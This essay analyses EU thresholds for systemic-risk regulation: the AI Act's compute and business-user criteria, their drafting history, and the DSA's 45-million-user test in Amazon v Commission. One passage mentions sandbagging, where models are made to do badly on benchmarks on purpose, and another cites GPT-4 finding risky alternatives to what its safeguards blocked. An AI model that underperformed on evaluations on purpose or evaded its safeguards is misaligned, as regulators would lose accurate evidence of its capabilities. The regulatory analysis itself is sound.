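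The threshold would become useless if developers stopped training larger base models and only improved the ones they have, because capabilities would then rise while compute barely increased. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. Training compute for notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and developers tended to use any savings from better algorithms to train larger models.

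The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker has argued that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem, since small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold does not have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate a smaller one under Annex XIII. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, similarly describe compute as an "initial filter" and an imperfect proxy for risk. This is a good defence as long as the Commission designates the dangerous models below the threshold and providers of harmless models above it successfully rebut the presumption that keeps those models in the class.

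The compute that companies report is also hard to check. The Commission could compare an estimate based on hardware with one based on parameters, or look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Cloud companies have records that would help, but Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission access to them, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

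### Measuring capability from benchmarks

A companion study for the JRC, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), sets out a more direct way to measure high-impact capabilities. It starts from existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Its examples cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and programming.

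Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, which suggests that the scores partly reflect a common general ability. *Principal components analysis* is a statistical method for finding such common factors. It combines each model's test scores into a single overall score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Tests whose scores correlate more strongly with the others get more weight.

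The regulator would choose a reference model and compare others with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analysis gives the four tests weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A new model that scores 80, 60, 70 and 90 has an overall score of 74. If the reference model scores 70, the new model counts as having high-impact capabilities. The statistics determine the weights, but the regulator chooses the reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to legal, policy and risk considerations.

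This approach would bring the test much closer to the legal definition, since the regulator could replace the reference model as the frontier moves. It would also catch efficient models that stay below 10^25 FLOP. However, it works only once there is a model to test, though a developer can forecast some scores beforehand. Developers may also have a reason to make their models do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose countermeasures to sandbagging, as well as a group of experts to choose the tests and an update every six months. The tests need frequent updates because a test on which all leading models score almost perfectly can no longer rank them.

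Benchmarks therefore work better as a second step after compute than as a replacement for it. The Commission could use compute to decide which providers must notify it, and benchmark scores to decide whose models stay in the class. In its guidelines, the Commission already asks a provider that contests the presumption for actual or forecast benchmark results.

### How many models are above the line

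Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. The count is undated, but Epoch AI describes Google's video model Veo 2, announced in December 2024, as recent. The count therefore probably dates from 2025 and is now too low.

The figure was an estimate even when it was new. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI notes in *Data on AI Models* that its coverage depends on what they make public. For some models, it infers the compute from benchmark scores or the developer's resources. Its list has no legal effect, and a model on it might not be for sale in the EU. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish its own list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

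Forecasts are much less certain. Using Epoch AI's data, Erben and colleagues projected the total number of models above the threshold on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals for the three dates together ran from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator could examine 25 models closely but not 2,007, so the forecast is of little help in planning. It seems clear, though, that the total will rise. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

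### The dispute over raising the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no formula or deadline. The Commission therefore has to decide whether a change is necessary, and in which direction.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). People with no such interest also support a revision, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is well known for warning about the dangers of AI.

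Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold would catch too many models, including previous-generation ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a higher one would let the regulator concentrate on a manageable number at the frontier. More generally, they warn that a threshold that covers more models could hamper innovation and make it harder to enter the market, particularly for research institutions and smaller developers. In late July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they have to deal with every model above 10^25 FLOP, they have less time for the few at the frontier.

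The main argument against raising the threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less and less compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP today is therefore more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold should go down. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude models that are more capable than those lawmakers had in mind when they chose 10^25. It would also have excluded Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of its time with published figures.

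Lowering the compute threshold would capture many old and modest models along with the efficient new ones, so Erben and colleagues regard it as a last resort. They add that a once-alarming model may no longer be alarming if society adapts to its capabilities, for example by using AI to defend against attacks that AI makes easier.

People disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold largely because they disagree about its purpose. Those who want it to track the most advanced models favour raising it, while those who want it to track a fixed level of danger favour lowering it. Article 3(64) of the AI Act favours the first view because it compares models with the most advanced ones, not with an absolute standard. On that reading, the case for raising the threshold is strong, but it is weaker in practice if the Commission has no time to examine capable models that fall below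 the new threshold.

Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem for long either. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 18 months, and a threshold of 10^26 would then be as outdated as 10^25 had been 18 months earlier. Erben and colleagues discuss tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at one tenth of its compute, so that it adjusts automatically. But developers could influence such a threshold by disclosing or hiding their largest runs, and smaller companies would find it hard to plan. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous monitoring by a permanent body of experts, with reviews twice a year and advance notice of likely changes.

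The Commission has moved slowly on updating the compute threshold. It planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about an update. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need to designate models below a raised threshold. Bertuzzi reported that by 9 April 2026 the Commission had neither committed to an update nor proposed a delegated act. The consolidated text that Osborne Clarke published on 30 July 2026 still has the threshold at 10^25.

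## Business users and reach in Annex XIII

When the Commission considers designating a model individually, it must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in full on its page *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

Criteria (a) to (c) measure what the developer put into the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The Commission can also gauge compute from the training's estimated cost, duration or energy consumption, which helps when a developer keeps its figures secret.

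Criteria (d) and (e) concern what the model can do. Under (d), the Commission considers the types of input and output the model handles, the state of the art for each type, and special types such as biological sequences. A model that works with DNA may therefore deserve attention even if a chatbot of the same size would not. Criterion (e) covers benchmark results and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model performs without extra training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has access to.

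The last two criteria in Annex XIII concern reach. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. The law presumes such an impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users. A larger number presumably carries more weight, but the annex sets no threshold.

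The annex also does not weight the criteria or set an overall threshold for designation. If a model is strong on one criterion and weak on the other six, the Commission has to assess all seven together.

The threshold of 10,000 registered business users and the 10^25 compute threshold both create presumptions, but the user threshold has a much weaker effect. Passing the compute threshold can be enough on its own to classify a model as having systemic risk, whereas reaching the user threshold creates only a presumption that the model meets one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

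### Who is a registered business user

The AI Act does not define "registered business user", and the wording of criterion (f) leaves several ways to count.

The annex refers to businesses to which a model "has been made available", not to businesses that use it. Suppose a cloud company offers a catalogue of 40 models to its 15,000 business customers in the EU. On a literal reading, each model has been made available to 15,000 registered business users, including a model that only 200 of them have tried. It would be odd to conclude that this model has a high impact on the market, and its usage records would be the obvious evidence against the presumption.

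Annex XIII sets no time limit either. A provider that had 6,000 business customers in 2025, lost them all and found 6,000 others in 2026 has made its model available to 12,000 businesses, though never to more than 6,000 at once.

Only businesses established in the EU count as business users here. An American retailer that ships to Europe from Texas does not count, but its Irish subsidiary does. A bank with 20,000 employees most naturally counts as one business user. Its employees might count as registered end-users under (g), but the annex does not specify whether end-users must register with the model's provider or can register with a company that has built the model into its own product.

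### Business users in the three laws

The DSA has no separate figure for businesses, since traders and shoppers go into the same total of active recipients.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) counts business users separately from end users. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services are an important gateway for businesses to reach consumers. Article 3(2) presumes that a service is such a gateway if it had both at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year. A business user is someone who uses the service commercially to provide goods or services to end users, such as a seller on a marketplace or a developer in an app store.

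| | DSA | DMA | AI Act, Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for businesses | None; they are part of the 45 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Which businesses count | All that use the service | Those that use it to supply end users | Registered ones; no further definition |
| Must they be active? | Yes, though exposure to content is enough | Yes | No; availability is enough |
| Period | Monthly, averaged over six months | One year | None |
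| Threshold for end users | 45 million, businesses included | 45 million a month | None |
| Effect of reaching the business threshold | Not applicable | Presumed gateway, if the service also has enough end users | Presumed high market impact, one of seven criteria |

Suppose a marketplace has 9,000 sellers and 50 million shoppers a month, all in the EU. It is above the DSA's threshold, and the sellers barely affect its user count. It falls short of the DMA's user thresholds because it needs 10,000 sellers. With 12,000 it would meet them, although the DMA also has financial conditions and requires the numbers to hold for three years.

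Suppose the marketplace gives every seller a writing assistant that runs on another company's general-purpose model. The model's provider has signed one contract, but 12,000 registered businesses can use its model through the assistant. It is unclear whether these businesses count under Annex XIII, because the annex refers to a model and they have access to a system built on it. If they do count, a single customer can be enough to trigger the presumption.

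### Where the 10,000 figure came from

The figure appears in a note of 17 October 2023 from the AI Act negotiations, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spain then held the Council's rotating presidency and was seeking a compromise with the Parliament.

The presidency outlined three sets of duties. The first covered all foundation models, the usual name then for general-purpose models. The second covered "very capable" foundation models, which a compute threshold would identify. The third covered general-purpose AI *systems* used "at scale", because wide adoption might bring higher risks. A system would be at scale if it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both numbers were in square brackets, which mark points still under negotiation.

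Providers would have had to assess and reduce the risks of such systems and let vetted outsiders test them for weaknesses. They could have asked for an exemption by showing that their system did not pose the risks that come with wide adoption.

The DMA is the most likely source of these numbers. The presidency could have taken the 45 million from the DSA, but the DMA pairs it with 10,000 business users. The passage that introduces the figures gives no source, and its test differs from the DMA's in joining the two numbers with "or" instead of "and" and in counting registered users instead of active ones.

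*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), written weeks after the political deal, found that the deal drew on elements of both the DSA and the DMA. It compared the deal's rebuttal procedure to the DMA's but did not trace the 10,000 figure. The matching numbers strongly suggest that the figure was borrowed from the DMA, but no document confirms this.

If the negotiators did take the figure from the DMA, they took it without the reason for it. In the DMA, a large number of business users suggests that many firms depend on one gateway to reach their customers. A firm that buys access to an AI model is usually buying an input, like accounting software, and often has several suppliers to choose from. Ten thousand business customers show that a model has spread through the economy, but the note contains no argument that its risks become systemic at that number.

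The October note also described business users as "developers", meaning people who build their own products on the system. The final annex omits this explanation. Without it, a dental practice that pays for a chatbot subscription may count as a business user, just like a software company that builds the model into an app. That would make the threshold of 10,000 business users much easier to reach.

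#### What became of the tier for widely used systems

Companies lobbied against the plan. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended dropping the tier for systems at scale. Google argued that the tier overlapped with the one for very capable models and addressed no specific risk that anyone had identified. It also doubted that anyone could count a model's users, since the same model runs in many applications.

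By 28 November the tier had disappeared, although the drafts do not show whether lobbying was the reason. The idea behind it survived in a different form. In a second note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of that date, the presidency applied the business-user figure to models. It proposed that a model should be a systemic-risk model if it met any of three conditions:

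- It had high-impact capabilities, which the law would presume above 10^26 FLOP.
- It had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the law would presume at 10,000 registered business users.
- The AI Office decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those in the first two conditions.

Under this version, reach alone was clearly enough. A provider with 10,000 registered business users would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, just like a provider above the compute threshold. This version no longer included the threshold of 45 million end users, and its annex of criteria for individual decisions did not mention users. The annex listed only the size of the model or its training data, the cost of training, and performance benchmarks.

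About a week later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, dropped reach as a separate condition. It moved the figure of 10,000 business users to the annex, next to the number of registered end-users, and lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. The Parliament and the Council reached their political agreement two days later. Fortune (2023) then reported that the 10,000 business users were one of several metrics the Commission could use to designate a model.

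The draft's condition on individual decisions still referred to capabilities or impact equivalent to those of "points a) and b)". The old point (b), on reach, no longer existed, and the new point (b) was the condition on individual decisions, so the condition referred to itself. The final Act corrected the cross-reference but kept the word "impact", which is a large part of why lawyers can now disagree about how much reach matters for designation.

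### Whether reach alone is enough

Article 51(1)(b), in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", but point (a) sets out only high-impact capabilities. In the November draft, "capabilities" corresponded to the condition on capabilities and "impact" to the condition on reach. In the final Act, "impact" corresponds to nothing in point (a), except perhaps the word "impact" in "high-impact capabilities".

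#### The case for reach

The argument that reach is enough for designation starts from the word "or". Lawyers generally assume that every word in a law has a purpose, and the words "or an impact" would be superfluous if the Commission could designate only models with high capabilities.

Recital 111 supports this view. It describes a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". It also includes the number of business and end users among the factors in the Commission's overall assessment.

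A further argument is based on the structure of Article 51, which classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets *any* of the listed conditions. The article does not separately require the Commission to prove that the model poses a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). On this view, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is simply the name of a class, and Article 51 is the only test for membership.

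In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the JRC, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) cite several of these passages to argue that the Commission may consider reach, though they propose it as one criterion among others.

#### The case against

The main obstacle is the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has three parts:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
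2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, *either* because of the models' reach *or* because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain.

A risk must satisfy all three parts. Because the second part uses "or", wide reach can satisfy it without foreseeable harm, but the first part still requires high-impact capabilities. The draft of 6 December used "and" instead, so it required both reach and harm. Changing "and" to "or" made reach more important in the second part but did not affect the first.

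The recitals also give less support to reach as a separate trigger than they first appear to. The sentence in recital 111 that joins capabilities and reach with "or" begins with the words "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". If so, it is hard to see how a model without such capabilities could present systemic risks. Under recital 110, these risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", but a factor that increases a risk does not necessarily create it.

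A recital can help to interpret an unclear article but cannot override a clear one. The phrase about reach in recital 111 matches, word for word, the condition that the negotiators removed from the article, so it is probably left over from the November version. That version made reach sufficient, and the negotiators replaced it with one that lists reach among seven criteria.

The argument that Article 51 is the only test also has a weakness. The definition of systemic risk still matters after classification, because the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can reassess whether a designated model still presents them. If a model had many customers but no high-impact capabilities, its provider would have few such risks to assess and a good argument for having the designation removed at the first opportunity.

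#### How strictly to read "specific"

The definition of systemic risk would exclude too much if "specific to the high-impact capabilities" meant that only the most advanced models pose the risk. Kutterer looked at the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. They included false statements, bias, disinformation, help with weapons and threats to cybersecurity. Researchers had already identified most of them in smaller, earlier models. One new risk came from the model's interaction with other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to what its safeguards blocked.

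A sensible reading is that high capabilities must make a systemic risk substantially worse, even if weaker models also pose it to some degree. The strictest reading is less sensible because even disinformation would hardly qualify under it. Lawmakers cannot have intended this, since recital 110 names disinformation and harmful bias among the examples of systemic risk.

Kutterer calls the AI Act's definitions tautological. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and systemic risk by reference to high-impact capabilities, but does not explain which capabilities create which risks. She expected this ambiguity to lead more providers to use their right of rebuttal.

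#### The stronger reading

The argument that reach alone is not enough for designation is stronger, mainly because it rests on a binding definition and a deliberate change in the text, while the opposing argument depends heavily on a recital. But the words "or an impact" should still have some meaning. Recital 111 suggests one by describing individual designation as a way to cover models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", meaning models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A model somewhat less capable than these could have an equivalent impact if far more businesses and people relied on it.

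On this reading, reach can make up for a moderate shortfall in capability, but not a complete lack of it. This interpretation gives effect to both the "or" in Article 51 and the link to capabilities in Article 3(65).

This limited role for reach does not fit the definitions perfectly. Article 3(64) reserves the term "high-impact capabilities" for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so strictly speaking a model slightly behind them has none. A court that applied both definitions literally would reject even this role for reach, but it would then have to explain why lawmakers wrote "or an impact".

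### A modest model with 12,000 business customers

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It scores far below the leading models on every benchmark, but it is cheap, and 12,000 firms in the EU pay to use it for sorting emails and drafting replies.

Under the November draft, the company would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks and then argue that its model was an exception. Under the final Act, it has no duty to notify. If the Commission does assess the model, it must presume a high impact on the market under criterion (f), even though the model's size, compute and benchmark results all suggest otherwise.

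A designation that relied on the 12,000 customers alone would be vulnerable in court. The company would argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would struggle to name a risk specific to them. The Commission could point to bias in the drafted replies, which thousands of firms would pass on to their own customers. That concern is real, but it comes from the model's wide use rather than from advanced capabilities.

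The result changes if the same company has distilled its model from a much larger one and the model scores almost as well as the leaders on benchmarks. Those scores would support designation by themselves, and the customers would strengthen the case. Such a model might already have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a), whatever its training compute.

The number of customers is most likely to be decisive for models between these extremes, such as one that was among the best eighteen months ago and that thousands of firms have since built into their products. Its capabilities are still considerable, though no longer exceptional, and a fault in it would affect many businesses at once.

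### Open weights with no registration

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Suppose 50,000 European companies download and run such a model, and the developer does not ask them to create an account. The model has wide reach but no registered business users, so the presumption in criterion (f) does not apply. The count under criterion (g) is also zero.

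In the October note, the presidency called the calculation "straight-forward" for systems that customers access through an API, a connection between the provider's computers and the customer's software. For systems that developers obtain from a software library, it wrote that someone still had to develop a method. The final annex contains no such method, though the Commission could add one by delegated act.

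Without registrations, the presumption does not apply, but the Commission can still try to use other evidence, such as surveys of businesses or information from companies that distribute the model, to prove that the model has a high impact on the market. Download counts are weak evidence because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, they do not show how many people use a model in a given period.

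Some of the model's users may also have registered with cloud companies, which often host open models and sell access to customers with accounts. Criterion (f) does not specify who must have made the model available or with whom the businesses must have registered, so the Commission could argue that the customers of every cloud company that hosts the model count towards the 10,000. The developer may not know how many of these customers there are, and it cannot stop the number from growing if its licence lets anyone host the model.

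Designation would also add more duties for such a developer than for the seller of a closed model. The AI Act exempts providers of open models from some of the basic documentation duties, but the exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. The developer would take on those duties as well as the additional ones that come with designation.

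## Why audience size is accepted as a measure of platform risk

Article 33 of the DSA makes audience size the test for platforms, whereas lawyers can argue about whether reach alone makes an AI model a systemic-risk model. Amazon challenged the platform test in *Amazon v Commission* (case T-367/23), and the General Court upheld it on 19 November 2025.

### The argument step by step

The case for counting users is scattered across recitals 75 and 76 of the DSA and the list of risks in Article 34. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

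1. A platform does harm mainly by exposing people to content or goods that others supply.
2. The more people use the platform, the more people a harmful post or product can reach.
3. Harm that can reach a large share of the population is a harm to society as well as to the individuals affected.
4. Regulators can observe the number of users, and the provider controls the design of the service.
5. The law should therefore place the heaviest duties on the providers with the most users.

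The link between exposure and harm is clearest for illegal content, the first risk in Article 34. A listing for a toy that can choke a child leads to harm only if someone finds it and buys the toy. The link also holds for most risks to minors and public health, but it is looser for some risks to fundamental rights. If a platform misuses its customers' personal data, the harm comes from the platform's own conduct rather than from users' posts, although it still grows with the number of customers.

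A platform with more users can expose more people to a harmful item. The number of people the item actually reaches also depends on how the platform recommends and moderates content.

According to recital 76, the risks of a platform may have a "disproportionate impact" once its users amount to a significant share of the EU's population. The number of people exposed does not by itself show a greater risk to society, since ten platforms with 5 million users each could expose as many people to a dangerous product as one platform with 50 million. One reason to worry more about the single large platform comes from the Commission's impact assessment for the DSA, which the General Court quotes. It describes the largest platforms as "de facto public spaces" for millions of citizens and businesses. Recital 75 similarly stresses their role in public debate and trade. A bad change to the large platform's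 ranking algorithm would also affect all 50 million people at once, while ten independent companies are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week.

User numbers are easier to observe than harm, though Zalando's case shows that users can be hard to count. The argument about control is stronger, because Article 34 covers risks that stem from the design or functioning of the service, which only the provider can change.

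### Amazon's claim that marketplaces form no "system"

In February 2023, Amazon reported more than 45 million monthly users for Amazon Store, and the Commission designated the store that April. Without disputing that figure, Amazon argued that Article 33(1) breached several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to equal treatment.

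Amazon's most ambitious argument was that marketplaces cannot pose systemic risks because they do not form a system. In finance, a systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one bank will spread to others, because banks lend to each other and depend on the same markets. Amazon argued that marketplaces have no such ties.

The General Court replied that the DSA aims instead to reduce risks that could reach a large share of the EU's population and so harm society at large. Marketplaces that are independent of each other can still cause such risks. Irene Kamara of Tilburg Law School told Courthouse News that this notion of risk "focuses on who may be harmed".

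This answer does much to justify the threshold, because if a systemic risk is one that could affect a large part of the population, a large audience is almost part of the definition. So the Commission had to show little more than that a marketplace can cause some of the harms in Article 34.

Amazon's own advertising terms helped to show this, because they prohibited political campaigning, religious advocacy, discriminatory content and pictures of children cycling without helmets. Amazon did not deny that people could use advertisements or reviews to spread such material. It also accepted that traders could sell illegal products on marketplaces, and did not dispute that some illegal content remained on its store despite its efforts. It claimed that dangerous products would not spread faster on a platform with more users, but produced no evidence. The Court added that, in any case, more people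 can buy those products on a platform with a larger audience.

The evidence of risk from large marketplaces is much stronger for unsafe products than for elections. Amazon's ban on political advertisements shows that it foresaw such advertisements, but doesn't show that a marketplace has ever distorted a vote. The Court nevertheless found no manifest error in the lawmakers' view that large marketplaces may cause risks under all four headings of Article 34(1).

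#### How much of the comparison with banks survives

Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, concludes that the Court has given systemic risk its own meaning under the DSA, in which connections between companies matter only if they increase the scale or impact of a risk. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, thinks this goes too far. He accepts that a platform can pose a systemic risk without any danger of contagion, but points out that the DSA still resembles banking supervision because it identifies the companies whose size could make them dangerous and requires them to act before harm occurs.

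Palumbo and Stanescu can both be right because they are mostly comparing different things, the meaning of a term and the style of a regulatory regime. They agree that the Court based its judgment on scale. They disagree more directly about whether the list of risks in Article 34 is complete. Palumbo finds hints in the judgment that it is, while Stanescu rightly replies that the Court never decided this.

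### What "manifestly inappropriate" means

The General Court agreed with Amazon that the extra duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they can be very costly and can force a company to reorganise or build complex technical solutions. The EU may limit a Charter right if the limit is set out in legislation, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate.

Proportionality usually involves asking whether a milder measure would achieve the same objective. EU courts apply it more loosely when lawmakers must make political, economic and social choices and complex assessments, and annul a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective.

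A company therefore cannot win merely by describing a better rule. Suppose a threshold based on user numbers selects 20 risky platforms and five harmless ones, and a more refined test would select only the 20 risky ones. The user threshold would probably be upheld because it still serves its purpose. The Court expressly said that the existence of less restrictive measures does not by itself establish an infringement.

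The Court rejected Amazon's complaints about cost for similar reasons. Amazon argued that the Commission's impact assessment had underestimated the expense, but such an assessment does not bind lawmakers. Neither Amazon nor bevh, the German e-commerce association that supported it, gave the Court an estimate of the cost of changing Amazon's computer systems. The Court added that consumer protection can justify even significant costs for some companies.

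### Why the Court accepted a bare number

Amazon and bevh proposed two other ways to select platforms. Lawmakers could have used "qualitative" criteria, as in telecommunications, and looked at what a platform does as well as how many people use it. Or they could have copied the DMA, which lets a company that meets the numerical thresholds argue that it should not be a gatekeeper. Amazon added that because few platforms reach 45 million users, the extra work for the Commission would be modest compared with the cost of designation to the companies.

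When it drafted the DSA, the Commission considered qualitative criteria, including a platform's effect on society and the economy. It rejected them because judging each case separately could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Neither Amazon nor bevh disputed that the process would take longer and cost the Commission more. The General Court found that sufficient, because the alternatives would have delayed the duties and used up resources that the Commission needs for its other tasks under the DSA.

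This is an argument about administration, and it does not show that a number identifies dangerous platforms more accurately than a closer examination would. It is persuasive against fully qualitative criteria, since a company with good lawyers could dispute for years whether its effect on society is large enough, but less so against a rebuttable presumption. Most providers might never contest a presumption, and lawmakers could have made the duties apply while the Commission considered any objections. The Court dealt with both proposals together and did not examine this possibility.

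Amazon also suggested exempting marketplaces. The Court had found that marketplaces can cause many of the listed risks, so it replied that an exemption could weaken the law's ability to reduce those risks.

#### The Commission's appeal

The Commission won the case but has appealed (Case C-47/26 P), according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). It argues that the General Court should not have let Amazon use a *plea of illegality*, which attacks the law behind a decision as part of a challenge to the decision itself. Before the General Court, the Commission had argued that Amazon was really challenging the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which it said have no direct legal connection with the designation. The Court disagreed because a designation applies Article 33(1) and would lose its legal basis if that provision were unlawful.

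The appeal therefore concerns who may question the threshold and how. If the Commission succeeds, Amazon Store will presumably stay designated, but the General Court's reasoning about systemic risk could lose some of its authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union notes that appeals to the Court of Justice are limited to points of law. This means the appeal will not produce new evidence about whether large platforms are more harmful than small ones.

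### Whether user numbers predict harm

The judgment establishes that lawmakers were entitled to choose audience size as a measure of platform risk. The Court did not rely on any comparison of the harm done by platforms of different sizes, so the judgment does not answer the empirical question of whether audience size predicts harm.

A simple formula shows what such a comparison would have to include:

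People harmed = users × share of users exposed to something harmful × share of those exposed who suffer harm

The DSA's threshold measures only the number of users. Suppose a large marketplace has 50 million users, one in 10,000 of whom sees a dangerous product in a given month, and a small, careless marketplace has 5 million users, one in 100 of whom does. The small marketplace would expose 50,000 people that month, and the large one 5,000.

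Amazon argued that illegal goods appear mainly on small marketplaces, social networks and the darknet, while large marketplaces have a reputation to protect. The General Court did not find this false. It reasoned that even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, they might fail in future, and that a failure on a platform of that size could expose many people to illegal goods.

User numbers are therefore a better guide to a platform's potential harm than to its actual harm. They are a reasonable basis for deciding which platforms must carry out a risk assessment, because the assessment can then examine what the formula's other two terms measure. They would be a poor basis for ranking platforms by danger. YouTube reports about nine times as many users as XNXX, the smallest designated platform, but this does not show that it does nine times as much harm.

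A size threshold makes large, well-run services pay for audits that may find little, and it exempts small services from those audits even when they are harmful.

### The cliff edge at 45 million

A fixed threshold treats nearly identical services very differently. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated the gaming platform Roblox, which had declared 46.6 million monthly users in the EU, and the discussion site Reddit, which had declared 57.2 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). With 4 percent fewer users, Roblox would have fallen below the threshold and avoided the extra duties, although its games, players and risks would have been much the same.

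Lawmakers set the threshold at 45 million users, or 10 percent of the EU population, because they needed a figure that companies could plan around. They did not derive it from evidence that harm jumps at that point. Any numerical threshold has this problem, and lawmakers acknowledged it in recital 76 of the Digital Services Act by calling 45 million an "operational threshold". Averaging user numbers over six months at least prevents one busy month from determining whether a platform is designated.

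The sharp cutoff is harder to defend because providers count users in different ways. Roblox was 1.6 million users from the threshold. Providers may largely choose how long a visit must last to be counted, and a different minimum could plausibly change a count by more than that.

Lawmakers could have made the threshold less abrupt by adding duties in stages as a platform's audience grows, for example by requiring a simpler risk assessment at 20 million users and an independent audit only at 45 million. That would have brought more companies under the Commission's supervision and given them more thresholds to dispute.

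Lawmakers asked for an early review of Article 33 so that they could adapt the threshold if necessary, and the European Commission published its report on 17 November 2025, two days before the Amazon judgment. The Commission found that the threshold is well adapted to a changing digital environment, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by the Polish communications regulator UKE. The Commission proposed the rule and now enforces it, so its finding is a sign that the threshold will stay rather than independent evidence that it works.

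### The same duties for a shop and a social network

Amazon also argued that the threshold breaches the principle of equal treatment. Under that principle, lawmakers may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective reason. Here too the General Court would intervene only if the distinction was arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate, and it rejected each of Amazon's comparisons.

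| Amazon compared... | Amazon's complaint | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| marketplaces with social networks, content-sharing services and search engines | They have the same duties, although marketplaces do not pose the same risks | Large marketplaces can also cause many of the risks in Article 34 |
| marketplaces with cloud and web-hosting services | Marketplaces play a similar part in spreading content, but the duties do not apply to those services | Spreading information to the public is more than a minor feature of a marketplace |
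| large marketplaces with small ones | Small ones have lighter duties, although illegal goods are more common there | A large marketplace can expose a significant part of the EU to illegal content |
| platforms in several countries with platforms in one | A platform can reach much of one country's population and stay below 45 million | Such a platform is less likely to cause risks at EU level |
| marketplaces with retailers | Both sell to consumers online, but the duties do not apply to retailers | A marketplace spreads other people's information, often without knowing what it contains |

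The answer about retailers is the most convincing. The DSA exempts a platform from liability for illegal material it does not know about, and does not require it to monitor everything its users post. Millions of sellers offer goods on Amazon Store. Without further duties, a platform of that size could unknowingly spread illegal listings widely and not be liable for them. A retailer chooses its own stock and has no such exemption.

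The Court's answer about single-country platforms is weaker. A platform used by everyone in Poland and nobody elsewhere would have fewer than 40 million users, so it could matter greatly in a Polish election and still not qualify. The Court replied that the EU has its own democratic process and that Amazon had not explained why some risks are purely national. This shows that a risk to democracy can arise at EU level, but not that a risk to one country's election is unimportant. The DSA measures a platform's reach against the population of the whole Union, which is the wrong population for a national election.

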